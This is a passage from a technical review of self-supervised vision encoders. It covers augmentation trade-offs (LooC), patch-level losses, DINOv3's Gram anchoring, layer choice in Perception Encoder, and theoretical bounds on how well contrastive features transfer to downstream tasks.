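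In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied the augmentations directly. They trained ResNet-50 encoders with MoCo for 500 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 125,000 images. They then trained two linear classifiers on the frozen features, one to identify the object and one to predict which of four angles the image had been rotated to.

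| Training | Rotation angle (%, guessing gives 25) | Object class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo, no rotation | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| LooC, with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |
| Supervised | 72.3 | 83.7 |

Adding random rotation to MoCo lowered accuracy by 18 points on the rotation test and by less than 2 on object classes. Part of the drop on the rotation test may come from matching differently rotated views, which trains the encoder to ignore orientation, and part from training on rotated pictures at all. In the third row, both views turn by the same angle, so the encoder has no need to ignore orientation, yet rotation accuracy is still about 16 points below the original. An encoder trained only on upright photographs probably gives a sideways one unusual features, which make its angle easy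 to detect.

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning). It creates several views of each photograph, and each extra view shares one setting with the first view and differs in the others. For the red flower, one extra view might have the same rotation but different colours, and another the same colours but a different rotation. Separate projection heads then use different rules for what counts as a match. The rotation head matches only the view with the same angle and treats the other views of the same flower as mismatches. Another head matches all the views. Since the heads share an encoder, its features have to contain both the angle and the colour.

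Adding a colour head in this way to a model that already had a rotation head raised its accuracy at identifying 1,010 plant and animal species from 40.0% to 44.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.2% to 79.2%. A researcher choosing between the two models by ImageNet-100 accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at identifying species.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained one model with heads for colour, rotation and texture, then gave a linear classifier the features of different heads, so they didn't need to retrain the model. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

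| Features given to the classifier | ImageNet-100 (%) | Species (%) | Flowers, 10 images per class (%) | Damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that ignores all three | 78.5 | 38.5 | 77.6 | 48.0 |
| The same, plus colour head | 79.7 | 42.9 | 79.5 | 47.1 |
| The same, plus rotation head | 81.5 | 41.4 | 80.0 | 52.6 |
| The same, plus texture head | 80.3 | 43.0 | 80.5 | 44.1 |
| All four heads | 82.2 | 45.9 | 81.9 | 48.0 |

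Colour-sensitive features add 4.4 points of accuracy on species classification but only 1.2 on ImageNet-100. Texture-sensitive features help with species classification but lower accuracy on damaged images by 3.9 points, presumably because noise and blur destroy texture first. Each extra head also gives the classifier more features, which could explain some of the gains but not the losses.

Rotation also helps one task and harms another. A LooC model with rotation scored 34.2% on household objects photographed from odd angles, compared with 29.2% for plain MoCo. On damaged images, it scored 42.7%, compared with 48.2% for plain MoCo.

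Much of LooC's advantage on species comes from its extra heads rather than its separate matching rules. With all three augmentations, ordinary MoCo reached 39.5%, MoCo with several heads 43.4%, and LooC with several heads 45.9%. The advantage is also smaller on the full ImageNet, where MoCo scored 47.8% on species and LooC 51.2%. All of these tests are classification tasks, so they show how augmentations change which classes an encoder can separate, but not how they affect segmentation or tracking.

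### Matching whole images or patches

An image-level loss trains only the summary of the picture, and the patch features improve as a side effect. Such a model would naturally do well on the ImageNet probe and worse on dense tasks. To test this, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained two Vision Transformers at each of four sizes, from ViT-S with 12 layers to ViT-H with 32, for 300 epochs on ImageNet. One model of each size used only DINO's image-level loss, while the other also used the patch-level loss from iBOT, the masked-patch task in DINOv2 and DINOv3.

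All the tests below use frozen encoders. Each cell gives the score without the patch loss, then with it.

| Encoder | ImageNet k-NN (%) | Segmentation, VOC (mIoU, %) | Detection, VOC (AP50) | Oxford landmarks (average precision) | Tracking, DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 70.9 / 71.3 | 53.1 / 56.0 | 42.9 / 44.0 | 13.3 / 12.0 | 60.1 / 59.3 |
| ViT-B | 76.4 / 77.0 | 65.6 / 67.9 | 52.6 / 54.3 | 14.6 / 13.7 | 61.8 / 55.5 |
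| ViT-L | 79.4 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 79.6 | 59.7 / 69.1 | 12.9 / 12.0 | 62.9 / 63.1 |
| ViT-H | 74.5 / 78.1 | 72.9 / 82.0 | 58.9 / 68.9 | 9.1 / 9.1 | 62.2 / 62.6 |

The patch loss improves classification, segmentation and detection at every model size, but by very different amounts. For ViT-L it adds 1.1 points on ImageNet and 7.7 on segmentation. This one choice can therefore make two ViT-L encoders with nearly the same ImageNet score differ greatly on a dense task.

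Tracking follows a different pattern. ViT-B gains 2.3 points on segmentation but loses 6.3 on tracking, and its tracker more often swaps the outlines of two similar dogs when they overlap. The tracking study with ResNet-50 encoders found hints of the same conflict in correlations among 14 models, whereas the two models compared here differ only in the patch loss and its masking. The conflict disappears in the two larger encoders, so the tasks do not always conflict.

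To find out what the patch loss changes, Weng and colleagues built two tests that need no labels. The first measures appearance by training a linear decoder to predict 122 numbers from the frozen features of each patch. These numbers are computed from the patch's pixels and include its average colour, edge directions and texture. The second measures correspondence by cropping a tenth of a picture, enlarging the crop to full input size, and finding the most similar patch in the whole picture for each patch of the crop. The score is the share of these matches that land in the region the crop came from.

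In the small encoders, the patch loss hurt correspondence, reducing correct matches at the last layer by about 11.8 points for ViT-S and 16.9 for ViT-B, and left appearance roughly unchanged. In the large encoders, it increased correct matches by 3.3 points for ViT-L and 4.0 for ViT-H, but made all six groups of appearance measurements harder to decode from the last layer. The largest losses were in edges and texture for ViT-H.

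A plausible reason is that the patch loss trains the student to match a teacher network's features rather than the pixels. If the teacher gives every patch of a building similar features, the student can lower its loss by doing the same, so training does less to make it distinguish one window from the next. In patch similarity maps for ViT-B trained with the patch loss, a patch on a window resembles the whole building, which fits this account. That similarity helps in a segmentation test because every patch of the building has the same label.

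Switching on the patch loss also masks the images that the student uses for its image-level loss, so the experiment changes two things at once. Weng and colleagues trained one model per setting, so differences as small as the 0.2-point tracking gain for ViT-L could be chance. Without the patch loss, ViT-H is 5 points worse than ViT-L on ImageNet. It may be too large for 1.28 million images, or its smaller batches may have hurt training. In either case, some of its gain from the patch loss could come from a general stabilising effect.

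### Training for longer

Longer training nearly always raises ImageNet probe accuracy, as in the comparison of six ResNet-50 methods trained for 100 to 800 epochs. Siméoni and colleagues found that it can lower segmentation scores at the same time. In their DINOv3 experiment, they kept the learning rate, the weight decay and the speed of the teacher's moving average constant after a short warm-up, so two checkpoints from one run differ only in the number of training steps.

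The DINOv3 paper tracks a 1.1-billion-weight encoder and the 6.7-billion-weight DINOv3 model through training. At regular intervals, it reports results for a linear classifier trained on the class token for ImageNet and a linear layer trained on the patch features for Pascal VOC segmentation. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout for both models. Segmentation scores peaked at about 200,000 steps and then fell, and the larger model's ended below its early scores.

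Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. At 4,096 images per step, the model had processed about 820 million images by step 200,000, roughly half the number in the largest part of the training set. The segmentation score therefore began to fall before the model could have processed most of its web images even once. The exception is ImageNet, which fills one batch in ten and which the model had gone through about 64 times by then.

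Siméoni and colleagues looked instead at how similar the patch features are to each other. At 200,000 steps, each patch's features were similar mainly to those of its neighbours and other parts of the same object. By 600,000 steps, they had also become similar to those of many unrelated patches. Over the same period, the patch features grew more similar to the class token, the vector that summarises the whole image. Segmentation was best when similarity to the class token was low.

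A calculation shows how the two changes can be connected. Suppose a patch on the flower and a patch on the sky have unrelated features of length 1, and training adds the same image-level vector, unrelated to both, to each of them. If the added vector has length 0.5, each patch has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with that vector and 0.2 with the other patch. If its length grows to 2, these similarities rise to 0.89 and 0.8, so comparing whole feature vectors by cosine similarity barely separates the flower from the sky.

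This explains only part of the decline, because the segmentation test uses a linear layer, which could learn to ignore a component that all patches share. The drop in the segmentation score suggests that the information specific to each patch also became weaker or noisier. Siméoni and colleagues distinguish this problem from an older one in large Vision Transformers, in which a few patches develop abnormally long feature vectors. They had added extra tokens called registers to prevent that, and the vector lengths stayed stable throughout training.

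They think this happens because the image-level loss gradually dominates the patch-level loss. They report the problem only in models larger than ViT-L, which has about 300 million weights, but other evidence suggests that it is more widespread. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training can harm dense tasks across 16 self-supervised methods with different losses, architectures and datasets.

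Weng and colleagues' results with small models also fit poorly with the idea that the image-level loss is responsible. In ViT-S and ViT-B, correspondence declined late in training when the patch loss was on, but mostly held steady or improved with the image-level loss alone. Correspondence and segmentation are different tests, and the patch loss did raise the final segmentation score at both sizes. Still, if the image-level loss were the only cause, removing the patch loss should have made the decline in correspondence worse.

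### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patch features with a new loss, Gram anchoring, which ties the similarities between patches to those in an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They call this checkpoint the Gram teacher. For an image with P patches, let $X_S$ be the matrix whose rows are the current model's patch features, each scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ be the same matrix for the Gram teacher. The loss is

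$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(x_i \cdot x_j - g_i \cdot g_j\right)^2$$

The product $X_S X_S^{\top}$ is a P-by-P table, called a Gram matrix, that contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. $X_G X_G^{\top}$ is the corresponding table for the Gram teacher. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, so the loss subtracts one table from the other, squares each entry and adds up the results. In the flower example, if the similarity between flower and sky was 0.2 in the early checkpoint and has drifted to 0.8, the squared difference is 0.36. Each pair appears twice in the table, so this one adds 0.72 to the loss. Each patch's similarity with itself is always 1, so it contributes nothing.

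The loss constrains only the similarities between patch features. If training rotated all the patch features together, every similarity would stay the same and the loss would remain zero. The model can therefore keep learning better features for naming objects while still distinguishing the flower from the sky.

The full objective in this phase is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Ref}} = w_D\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + w_{DK}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DKoleo}} + w_{\text{Gram}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}$$

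The first two terms are the image-level and patch-level losses from the earlier phase. The third spreads the features of different images evenly through the feature space, and the weights w balance the terms. Siméoni and colleagues add the Gram term only after a million steps, when the patch features have badly degraded, and apply it only to large crops. Every 10,000 steps, they replace the Gram teacher with the current moving-average teacher.

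Dense results improved within the first 10,000 steps of anchoring. The patch-level loss also began to fall faster, while the image-level loss hardly changed. In a further refinement, the Gram teacher processes images at twice the usual resolution. Shrinking its feature maps to the student's size then smooths out stray patches.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet probe (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) |
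|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Checkpoint at 200,000 steps, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Checkpoint at 200,000 steps, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Checkpoint at 100,000 steps, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Anchoring raises the ADE20K score by up to 5.4 points and lowers the ImageNet score by 0.2 to 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the drift in patch similarities was harmful, because correcting them improved two dense tasks that use different labels. A Gram teacher from a million steps, whose own patch similarities had already degraded, gave worse results than an early one. The table uses ADE20K and NYUv2, while the original fall was on Pascal VOC, so it does not show how much of that fall anchoring reversed.

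When Siméoni and colleagues trained the repaired model for another 10,000 steps on larger images, they had to keep the Gram term to prevent its dense results from deteriorating significantly. The smaller models they trained to imitate the finished one did not have this problem, even though they learned from the same image-level and patch-level losses for more than a million steps. Their teacher was fixed and its features had already been repaired, so the deterioration may come from a teacher and student that drift together, and not from the losses or the number of steps alone.

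Weng and colleagues tested Gram anchoring on their ViT-B and ViT-L models trained with both losses. They started anchoring at epoch 260 of 300 and compared two Gram teachers, each taken from epoch 250. The standard teacher came from the same kind of model, also trained with both losses. The alternative came from the model trained with only the image-level loss, which had kept better correspondence in ViT-B and better appearance information in ViT-L. Both versions updated the teacher three times from the model in training, so they differed only in the initial teacher.

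For ViT-B, anchoring restored correspondence. DAVIS tracking rose from 55.5 to 57.6 with the standard teacher and to 61.4 with the alternative, close to the 61.8 of the model trained without the patch loss. Correct patch matches rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the standard teacher and to 40.8% with the alternative. Appearance, segmentation and detection scores changed little.

For ViT-L, the standard teacher improved segmentation and detection but lowered the tracking score. The alternative improved tracking and the detection of copied images but did somewhat worse on segmentation and detection. It also made all six kinds of appearance information easier to decode from the last layer, though none became as easy to decode as in the model without the patch loss. The share of correct patch matches fell.

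Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor preserves its teacher's pattern of similarities, including any faults, so it can stop further drift but cannot supply information that the teacher lacks. They also point out that the loss compares patches within one view of an image, while correspondence requires features that stay alike across views. These explanations remain hypotheses, and the experiments were smaller in scale than DINOv3's. The largest anchored model has about a twentieth as many weights and trained only on ImageNet. In both studies, anchoring improved segmentation, but a better segmentation score does not show that the features have recovered in every other respect.

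### Which layer supplies the features

Users choose the layer after training, so its effect is easy to isolate by changing only the layer and keeping the encoder, images and labels the same. The tracking study had already found that the last stage of a ResNet-50 is often the wrong one. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PEcore, the caption-trained encoder in the DINOv3 comparison, extends the comparison of layers to much larger models and tests nine encoders at every layer.

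The table below shows five of the nine. Each cell gives the best layer's score and position, then the last layer's score. Tracking uses the raw features, and the depth test trains a larger head than DINOv3's linear layer, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Encoder | Layers | Tracking, DAVIS | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
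| PEcore | 50 | 56.8 (32) / 42.8 | 41.5 (44) / 38.6 | 0.249 (39) / 0.309 |
| AIMv2 | 24 | 54.7 (13) / 29.3 | 41.6 (20) / 31.9 | 0.311 (16) / 0.326 |
| SigLIP 2 | 40 | 43.5 (32) / 38.8 | 42.1 (34) / 41.3 | 0.302 (34) / 0.324 |
| DINOv2, 0.3 billion weights | 24 | 58.7 (23) / 58.2 | 47.3 (24) / 47.3 | 0.297 (23) / 0.308 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion weights | 40 | 58.5 (40) / 58.5 | 48.7 (37) / 48.4 | 0.279 (27) / 0.290 |

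The choice of layer changes the ranking. On depth, PEcore ranks fourth of the nine encoders when each is evaluated at its last layer, and first when each is evaluated at its best layer. On tracking, the same switch moves AIMv2 from last place to fifth. DINOv3's comparison used last-layer features throughout, which must account for part of PEcore's poor results on all three tasks there.

The two DINOv2 encoders lose almost nothing at the last layer on these tasks, while the caption-trained encoders can lose up to 25 points. The pattern reverses on tasks far from DINOv2's training. When the PEcore researchers connected each layer to a language model and tested it on questions about images, DINOv2's middle layers did best and its final layers did much worse. They interpret this as the last layers specialising in the training objective, so the loss is smallest for tasks that resemble it.

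Changes across PEcore's layers suggest a possible mechanism. Up to layer 32, each patch draws mainly on nearby patches. At layer 33, several background patches abruptly start storing information about the whole image, and every other patch begins to draw on them. Tracking, which compares raw patch features, performs best just before this change. Segmentation and depth estimation, which use trained heads and benefit from information about what is in the image, perform best at later layers.

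Changes to the training recipe affected the best and last layers differently. The PEcore researchers started with a standard caption-trained ViT-L, made changes such as raising the image resolution in steps and adding augmentations, and tested frozen features on COCO detection after each one. Together they raised the best layer's score by almost 10 AP, but the last layer stopped improving after the second change. Larger batches and a higher learning rate, which help the model fit its training loss, did not improve the best layer.

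Further training can move the useful features to the end of the network. The researchers trained PEcore's last layer to imitate both its own layer 41 and the patch similarities in the object outlines of SAM 2.1, a segmentation model. Last-layer tracking rose from 42.8 to 61.5 and segmentation from 38.6 to 48.9. Imitating layer 41 alone worked for segmentation and depth but fell short on tracking. Using the outlines alone improved tracking but lowered everything else. Weng and colleagues found a similar split between semantic tasks and correspondence.

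Even tasks on the same photographs can favour different layers. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) applied identical linear probes to DINOv2 features of indoor scenes from NYUv2. Surface normals were easiest to predict from layer 18, depth from layer 21 and object classes from layer 24. The images and the frozen encoder were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks.

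Depth scores do not always peak early, however. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that a linear regression predicted depth increasingly well towards the last layer of a 24-layer DINOv3. That test used only 100 images and one of the smaller distilled models, whereas depth scores for the large DINOv3 peak around layer 32 of 40. Training the small model to imitate the large model's final output may have pushed geometric information towards its last layers.

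The effect of training length can also depend on the layer. In *On the Generalization and Causal Explanation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Qiang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained SimCLR, BYOL, Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICRegL on five image datasets, including ImageNet, and saved a checkpoint every five epochs. For each checkpoint, they trained one classifier on an early layer and another on the last layer, and averaged five runs. As training continued, accuracy from the early layer rose and levelled off, while accuracy from the last layer rose, fell and then levelled off. They interpret this as the late layers memorising the training images.

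Their results conflict with the retraining experiments by Chen and He, in which last-layer ImageNet probe accuracy improved with training length up to 800 epochs for SimCLR, BYOL and SwAV. One possible reason is that Chen and He trained a separate model for each length, with the learning rate falling towards zero by the end, whereas checkpoints from the middle of a longer run are saved before the learning rate has fallen that far. A fall in test accuracy is also weak evidence of memorisation, since the late layers could instead be specialising in the pretext task, as they seem to in PEcore.

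## What theory says about features that transfer

The controlled experiments measure how much one augmentation or loss function reduces performance on each task. Proofs can show which of these drops no encoder can avoid, and under what conditions good features are guaranteed to transfer.

### Why no encoder serves every task

Suppose two photographs are identical except that the flower is red in one, $x_r$, and green in the other, $x_g$, and an encoder f gives both the same features. A head h computes its output from the features alone, so whatever h is,

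$$f(x_r) = f(x_g) \;\Rightarrow\; h(f(x_r)) = h(f(x_g))$$

If the task is to classify colour, the head must misclassify one of the two photographs, so its error is 50% when both are equally common. Randomness doesn't help, because a head that predicts "red" with probability q is right about the red flower with probability q and about the green one with probability 1 − q, which averages to one half. A head that outputs probabilities does best by giving each colour one half, for a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model with access to the pixels could reach zero.

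If an encoder maps two inputs to the same representation, no head can tell them apart, and someone can always define a task that requires doing so. Only an encoder that never merges two inputs could serve every conceivable task. Copying the pixels meets this condition, but the head must then learn each task from raw pixels. Universality is therefore always relative to a family of tasks.

Real encoders rarely give two different photographs exactly the same features. If the features of the two flowers differ by a small distance η, a linear head with weight vector w gives them scores that differ by at most ‖w‖η. A head with large weights may still separate them, but small random variations in the features can then obscure the difference. This is probably why matching differently coloured views weakens colour information without removing it. Fine-tuning can avoid this limit entirely because it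 changes the encoder f.

### Bounds based on shared classes

For a suitable family of tasks, theorists can prove that an encoder that does well on the pretext task must also do well downstream. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar et al., 2019) gave an early bound of this kind. It assumes that every image comes from a hidden "latent class", such as daisies or dogs. The two images in a positive pair are drawn independently from one class, and the negative comes from another class draw, made independently of the first. Downstream tasks use the same classes and the same distribution of images within each class.

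For an image x, a positive x⁺ and a negative x⁻, the contrastive loss is $\ell(v)$ with $v = f(x)\cdot(f(x^+) - f(x^-))$. One choice for ℓ is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v). Another is log₂(1 + e^(−v)). Both equal 1 when v is zero. Let $L_{un}$ be the average of this loss, and let τ be the probability that the positive and negative classes happen to be the same. Then

$$L_{sup} \le \frac{L_{un} - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

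where $L_{sup}$ is the loss on a two-class task, averaged over all pairs of classes, for a classifier that compares an image with the average features of each class.

The proof starts from the contrastive loss, which compares x with one random image from each of two classes. Because ℓ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing those images with their class averages cannot increase the average loss. If the two classes differ, which happens with probability 1 − τ, the resulting loss is that of the two-class classifier. If they are the same, the averages cancel, so v is zero and the loss is 1. So $L_{un}$ is at least (1 − τ)$L_{sup}$ + τ, and rearranging gives the bound.

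With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1. If training reaches a contrastive loss of 0.28, the bound is (0.28 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.2. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 1, so the average error on two-class tasks is at most 20%. Training on a finite sample adds a term to the bound, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The bound covers only the average task, but a universal representation must do well on every task. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so failing to distinguish one pair at all adds only 1.1 points to the average error. Features can also average well on two-class tasks and do poorly on a harder one, as in Arora and colleagues' own experiment on CIFAR-100. They used labels to draw positive pairs from the same class, as the theory requires. A linear classifier on the resulting features averaged 93.2% accuracy on two-class tasks but only 36.9% on all 100 classes. Features from supervised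 training reached 69.9% on the 100-class task, even with the simpler class-average classifier.

An encoder with good features may also have a high contrastive loss. Suppose an encoder gives red flowers the features (1, 3) and green flowers (−1, 6), where the first number records colour and the second something irrelevant. A linear probe can classify the flowers perfectly using the first number alone. The contrastive loss compares whole vectors, so the irrelevant number dominates. For a red flower with a green negative, v (the inner product with the positive minus that with the negative) is −7 and the hinge loss is 8, while for a green flower with a red negative the loss is 0. Half of all negatives come from the same class and have a loss of 1, so the average is 2.5. An encoder that maps every image to zero has a loss of only 1, so contrastive training would favour it over the useful encoder.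 Arora and colleagues use a similar example to show that, without further assumptions, no bound can guarantee features as good as the best the encoder could have learned.

### Bounds based on overlapping views

The two views in a pair come from one photograph and are far from independent. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021), HaoChen, Wei and colleagues dropped the independence assumption and described the data as a graph whose nodes are all possible augmented images. The weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a random photograph yields both as its two views. Two photographs of very different French bulldogs may share no view, but a chain of other bulldog photographs, each resembling the next, can still connect them.

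They then train the encoder with a "spectral" contrastive loss, which resembles SimCLR's:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Minimising this loss is equivalent to finding the best approximation of the graph's normalised table of edge weights with k features. The solution consists of the table's k leading eigenvectors, up to changes that don't affect a linear probe. When the graph splits into separate clusters, these eigenvectors are constant on each cluster, apart from a scaling, so a linear probe can identify an image's cluster.

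The guarantee needs three assumptions. A classifier must be able to predict the label from a single view with an error of at most α. The graph must not split into too many weakly connected pieces, and ρ measures how strongly the pieces remain connected in the best such split. The network must also be able to represent the ideal solution. The best linear probe then has an error of at most about α/ρ², up to constants and logarithmic factors.

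HaoChen and colleagues sketch the proof for two classes. Let g be the vector of zeros and ones that labels all N views, and let L be the graph's Laplacian, the identity matrix minus the normalised table. Then gᵀLg is the total weight of the edges between views with different labels. Each view reveals its label except with probability α, so two views of one photograph have different labels with probability at most 2α, and gᵀLg is at most Nα. The vector g is the sum of a part that the k features can express linearly and a remainder. The remainder's squared length times λ, the (k+1)th smallest eigenvalue of L, is at most gᵀLg. The best linear function of the features therefore has a squared error of at most α/λ per view. A wrong prediction is off by at least one half, so the predictions are wrong for at most a fraction 4α/λ of the views. If α is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the error is at most 4%. Cheeger's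 inequality, from graph theory, then relates λ to ρ².

This bound covers any task whose classes are unions of clusters, so it guarantees universality over that family of tasks. Telling the red flowers from the green ones can fall outside the family, because strong colour distortion can turn both into the same greyish view, which connects them in the graph. No classifier can then recover the colour from that view, so α for the colour task is large and the bound guarantees nothing. The same encoder still has a strong guarantee for telling flowers from dogs, because α for that task is tiny.

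The theorem also requires more than twice as many features as clusters, so the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 cover at most 1,023 clusters, about one for each ImageNet class. Real classes contain many sub-groups, such as daisies in a vase and daisies in a field, so the theorem would need more features to cover them all.

Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, reached a bound that also applies to SimCLR's kind of loss and to that of Barlow Twins. It rests on three properties:

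- Alignment: all views of an image have nearly the same features, within a distance ε, except for a small share R of images.
- Separation of class centres: the average features of different classes are far enough apart.
- Concentration of augmented data: at least a share σ of each class forms a "main part", in which any two images have some pair of views within a distance δ of each other.

Two dogs photographed against different backgrounds may look very different, but crops of their heads look alike, and the proof uses these crops to link the photographs. Alignment puts each photograph within ε of its own crop in feature space. The two crops differ by at most δ in pixel space, so if the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, their features differ by at most Lδ. The two photographs are therefore within 2ε + Lδ of each other in feature space, even though the loss never compares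 them directly. If the class centres are far enough apart, the nearest-centre classifier misclassifies at most a share (1 − σ) + R of the images.

"Far enough apart" can be a severe condition. For features of length 1, the inner product of any two class centres must be below

$$1 - \rho_{\max} - \sqrt{2\rho_{\max}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta, \qquad \rho_{\max} = 2(1-\sigma) + \frac{R}{p_{\min}} + \sigma(L\delta + 2\varepsilon)$$

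where $p_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class and Δ measures how far the centres fall short of length 1. (This ρ is unrelated to the graph's.) Take ten equally common classes with σ = 0.99, R = 0.001, Lδ = 0.02, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1. The centres' inner products must then be below about 0.51, which is easy to meet, and the error is at most 1.1%. With 1,000 classes and everything else unchanged, R/$p_{\min}$ rises from 0.01 to 1 and the threshold falls to about −1.6. Inner products of such vectors can't be lower than −1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

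Training can improve alignment and separation, but the choice of augmentations determines concentration. Stronger augmentations bring images of a class closer together, and Huang, Yi and colleagues found in experiments that concentration correlates strongly with downstream accuracy. They also assume that images of different classes never share a view. Colour distortion helps concentrate each class when the task is to tell flowers from dogs, but it violates this assumption when the task is to tell red flowers from green ones.

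### What an ideal representation looks like

These bounds apply to particular losses. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022), Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues instead fixed a family of tasks and asked which encoders would be best for all of them. They grouped inputs that are equivalent under the augmentations, and the family contains every task whose labels are constant within each group. For an encoder trained to ignore colour, the two flowers fall into one group, so naming the colour is outside the family.

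An encoder is "population optimal" if, for every task in the family, some linear probe makes no errors. It is "sample optimal" if it also gives the lowest possible worst-case error for probes trained on limited labels, at every number of labels. Dubois and colleagues prove that an encoder is sample optimal for linear probes if and only if it meets three conditions:

- A linear classifier can predict an input's group from its features.
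- All inputs in a group have the same features.
- The features span at least C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of groups.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the last and least obvious condition with four groups: cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. Suppose an encoder with two features puts cats at (0, 0), dogs at (1, 0), oranges at (0, 1) and lemons at (1, 1). A two-way task gives each group one of two labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tasks, and a linear probe must separate the labels with one straight line.

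| Kind of labelling | Number | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups share a label | 2 | 2 |
| One group differs from the other three | 8 | 8 |
| Two neighbouring corners against the other two | 4 | 4 |
| Two opposite corners against the other two | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The tasks a linear probe fails on are those that separate cats and lemons from dogs and oranges, whichever pair is labeled positive. The probe scores each point as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The scores for cats and lemons add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for dogs and oranges. These sums couldn't be equal if one pair had positive scores and the other had negative scores. The probe can still separate any single group from the other three perfectly.

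Adding a third feature solves the problem if it is 1 for lemons and 0 for the other groups. Lemons are then at (1, 1, 1), and the four points no longer lie in one plane. The probe now has four adjustable numbers, three weights and b, so matching the four scores means solving four independent linear equations in four unknowns. A solution exists for any scores, so all 16 labellings are separable. A third feature that was zero for every group would change nothing, which is why the condition counts the dimensions that the features span.

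The shortage worsens quickly as the number of groups grows. For ten points in general position and two features, a standard formula gives only 92 separable two-way labellings out of 1,024. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features could meet the condition for at most 2,049 groups. Under SimCLR's augmentations, nearly every ImageNet photograph may be its own group, in which case no encoder in use comes close to meeting the condition.

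Most of the impossible labellings are tasks nobody would want, such as separating cats and lemons from dogs and oranges. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the tasks in their family are meaningful and that the ideal features for the meaningful ones would be different. Failing the condition therefore doesn't prove an encoder is bad for practical tasks.

The condition also depends on the head. A nonlinear head can separate one pair of opposite corners of the square from the other with just two features, for example by computing x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 0 for cats and lemons and 1 for dogs and oranges. More flexible heads generally need fewer dimensions. Attentive probes also score better than linear probes on MAE features because those features contain information that a linear probe cannot use.

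### The price of a larger family

When all inputs in a group share the same features, one labelled example is enough to classify the whole group. The only errors come from groups that the labelled data missed. For C equally common groups and n labelled examples, the worst-case error of an ideal encoder is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^n$$

With 1,000 groups and 1,000 labels, the formula gives a worst-case error of 37%, and with 5,000 labels it gives 0.7%. If the encoder starts to distinguish red from green, every group splits in two, and the worst-case error with 2,000 groups and 1,000 labels is 61%. Colour tasks become solvable, but tasks that don't depend on colour need twice as many labels for the same guarantee. The formula understates the worst case when some groups are rare. With two groups and ten labels it gives 0.1%, but if one group makes up only one eleventh of the images, the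 error can reach 3.5%.

Dubois and colleagues conclude that augmentations should be as strong as possible while preserving the labels. This is good advice for one task or a few similar ones, but someone who wants a universal encoder can't follow it fully, because fewer augmentations preserve every label as tasks are added. Xiao and colleagues found that adding a colour-sensitive head raised accuracy on species classification and slightly lowered it on ImageNet-100, which is the direction the formula suggests.

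The theory also leads to changes in training. Dubois and colleagues prove that an encoder trained to predict each input's group with logistic regression would be sample optimal, given enough features, equally common groups and unlimited data. They treat existing methods as approximations to this ideal because nobody knows the groups in advance. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) similarly derives contrastive losses as approximations to a supervised loss.

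SimCLR falls short of the ideal because it applies its projection head to both views. The loss then shapes only the output of the head, and a nonlinear head can produce well-separated outputs from features that lie on a square. Dubois and colleagues therefore remove the head from one branch, so that the loss acts on the features in the same way as a linear probe. They call the result CISSL. A second method, DISSL, trains the encoder to predict clusters, as SwAV and DINO do. They tested each change in turn with ResNet-18 encoders on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

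| Change (cumulative) | Contrastive, linear probe (%) | Cluster-predicting, linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (SimCLR or DINO) | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| New objective (CISSL or DISSL) | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| 2,048 features instead of 512 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| 1,000 epochs instead of 300 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Stronger augmentations | 51.0 | 50.6 |

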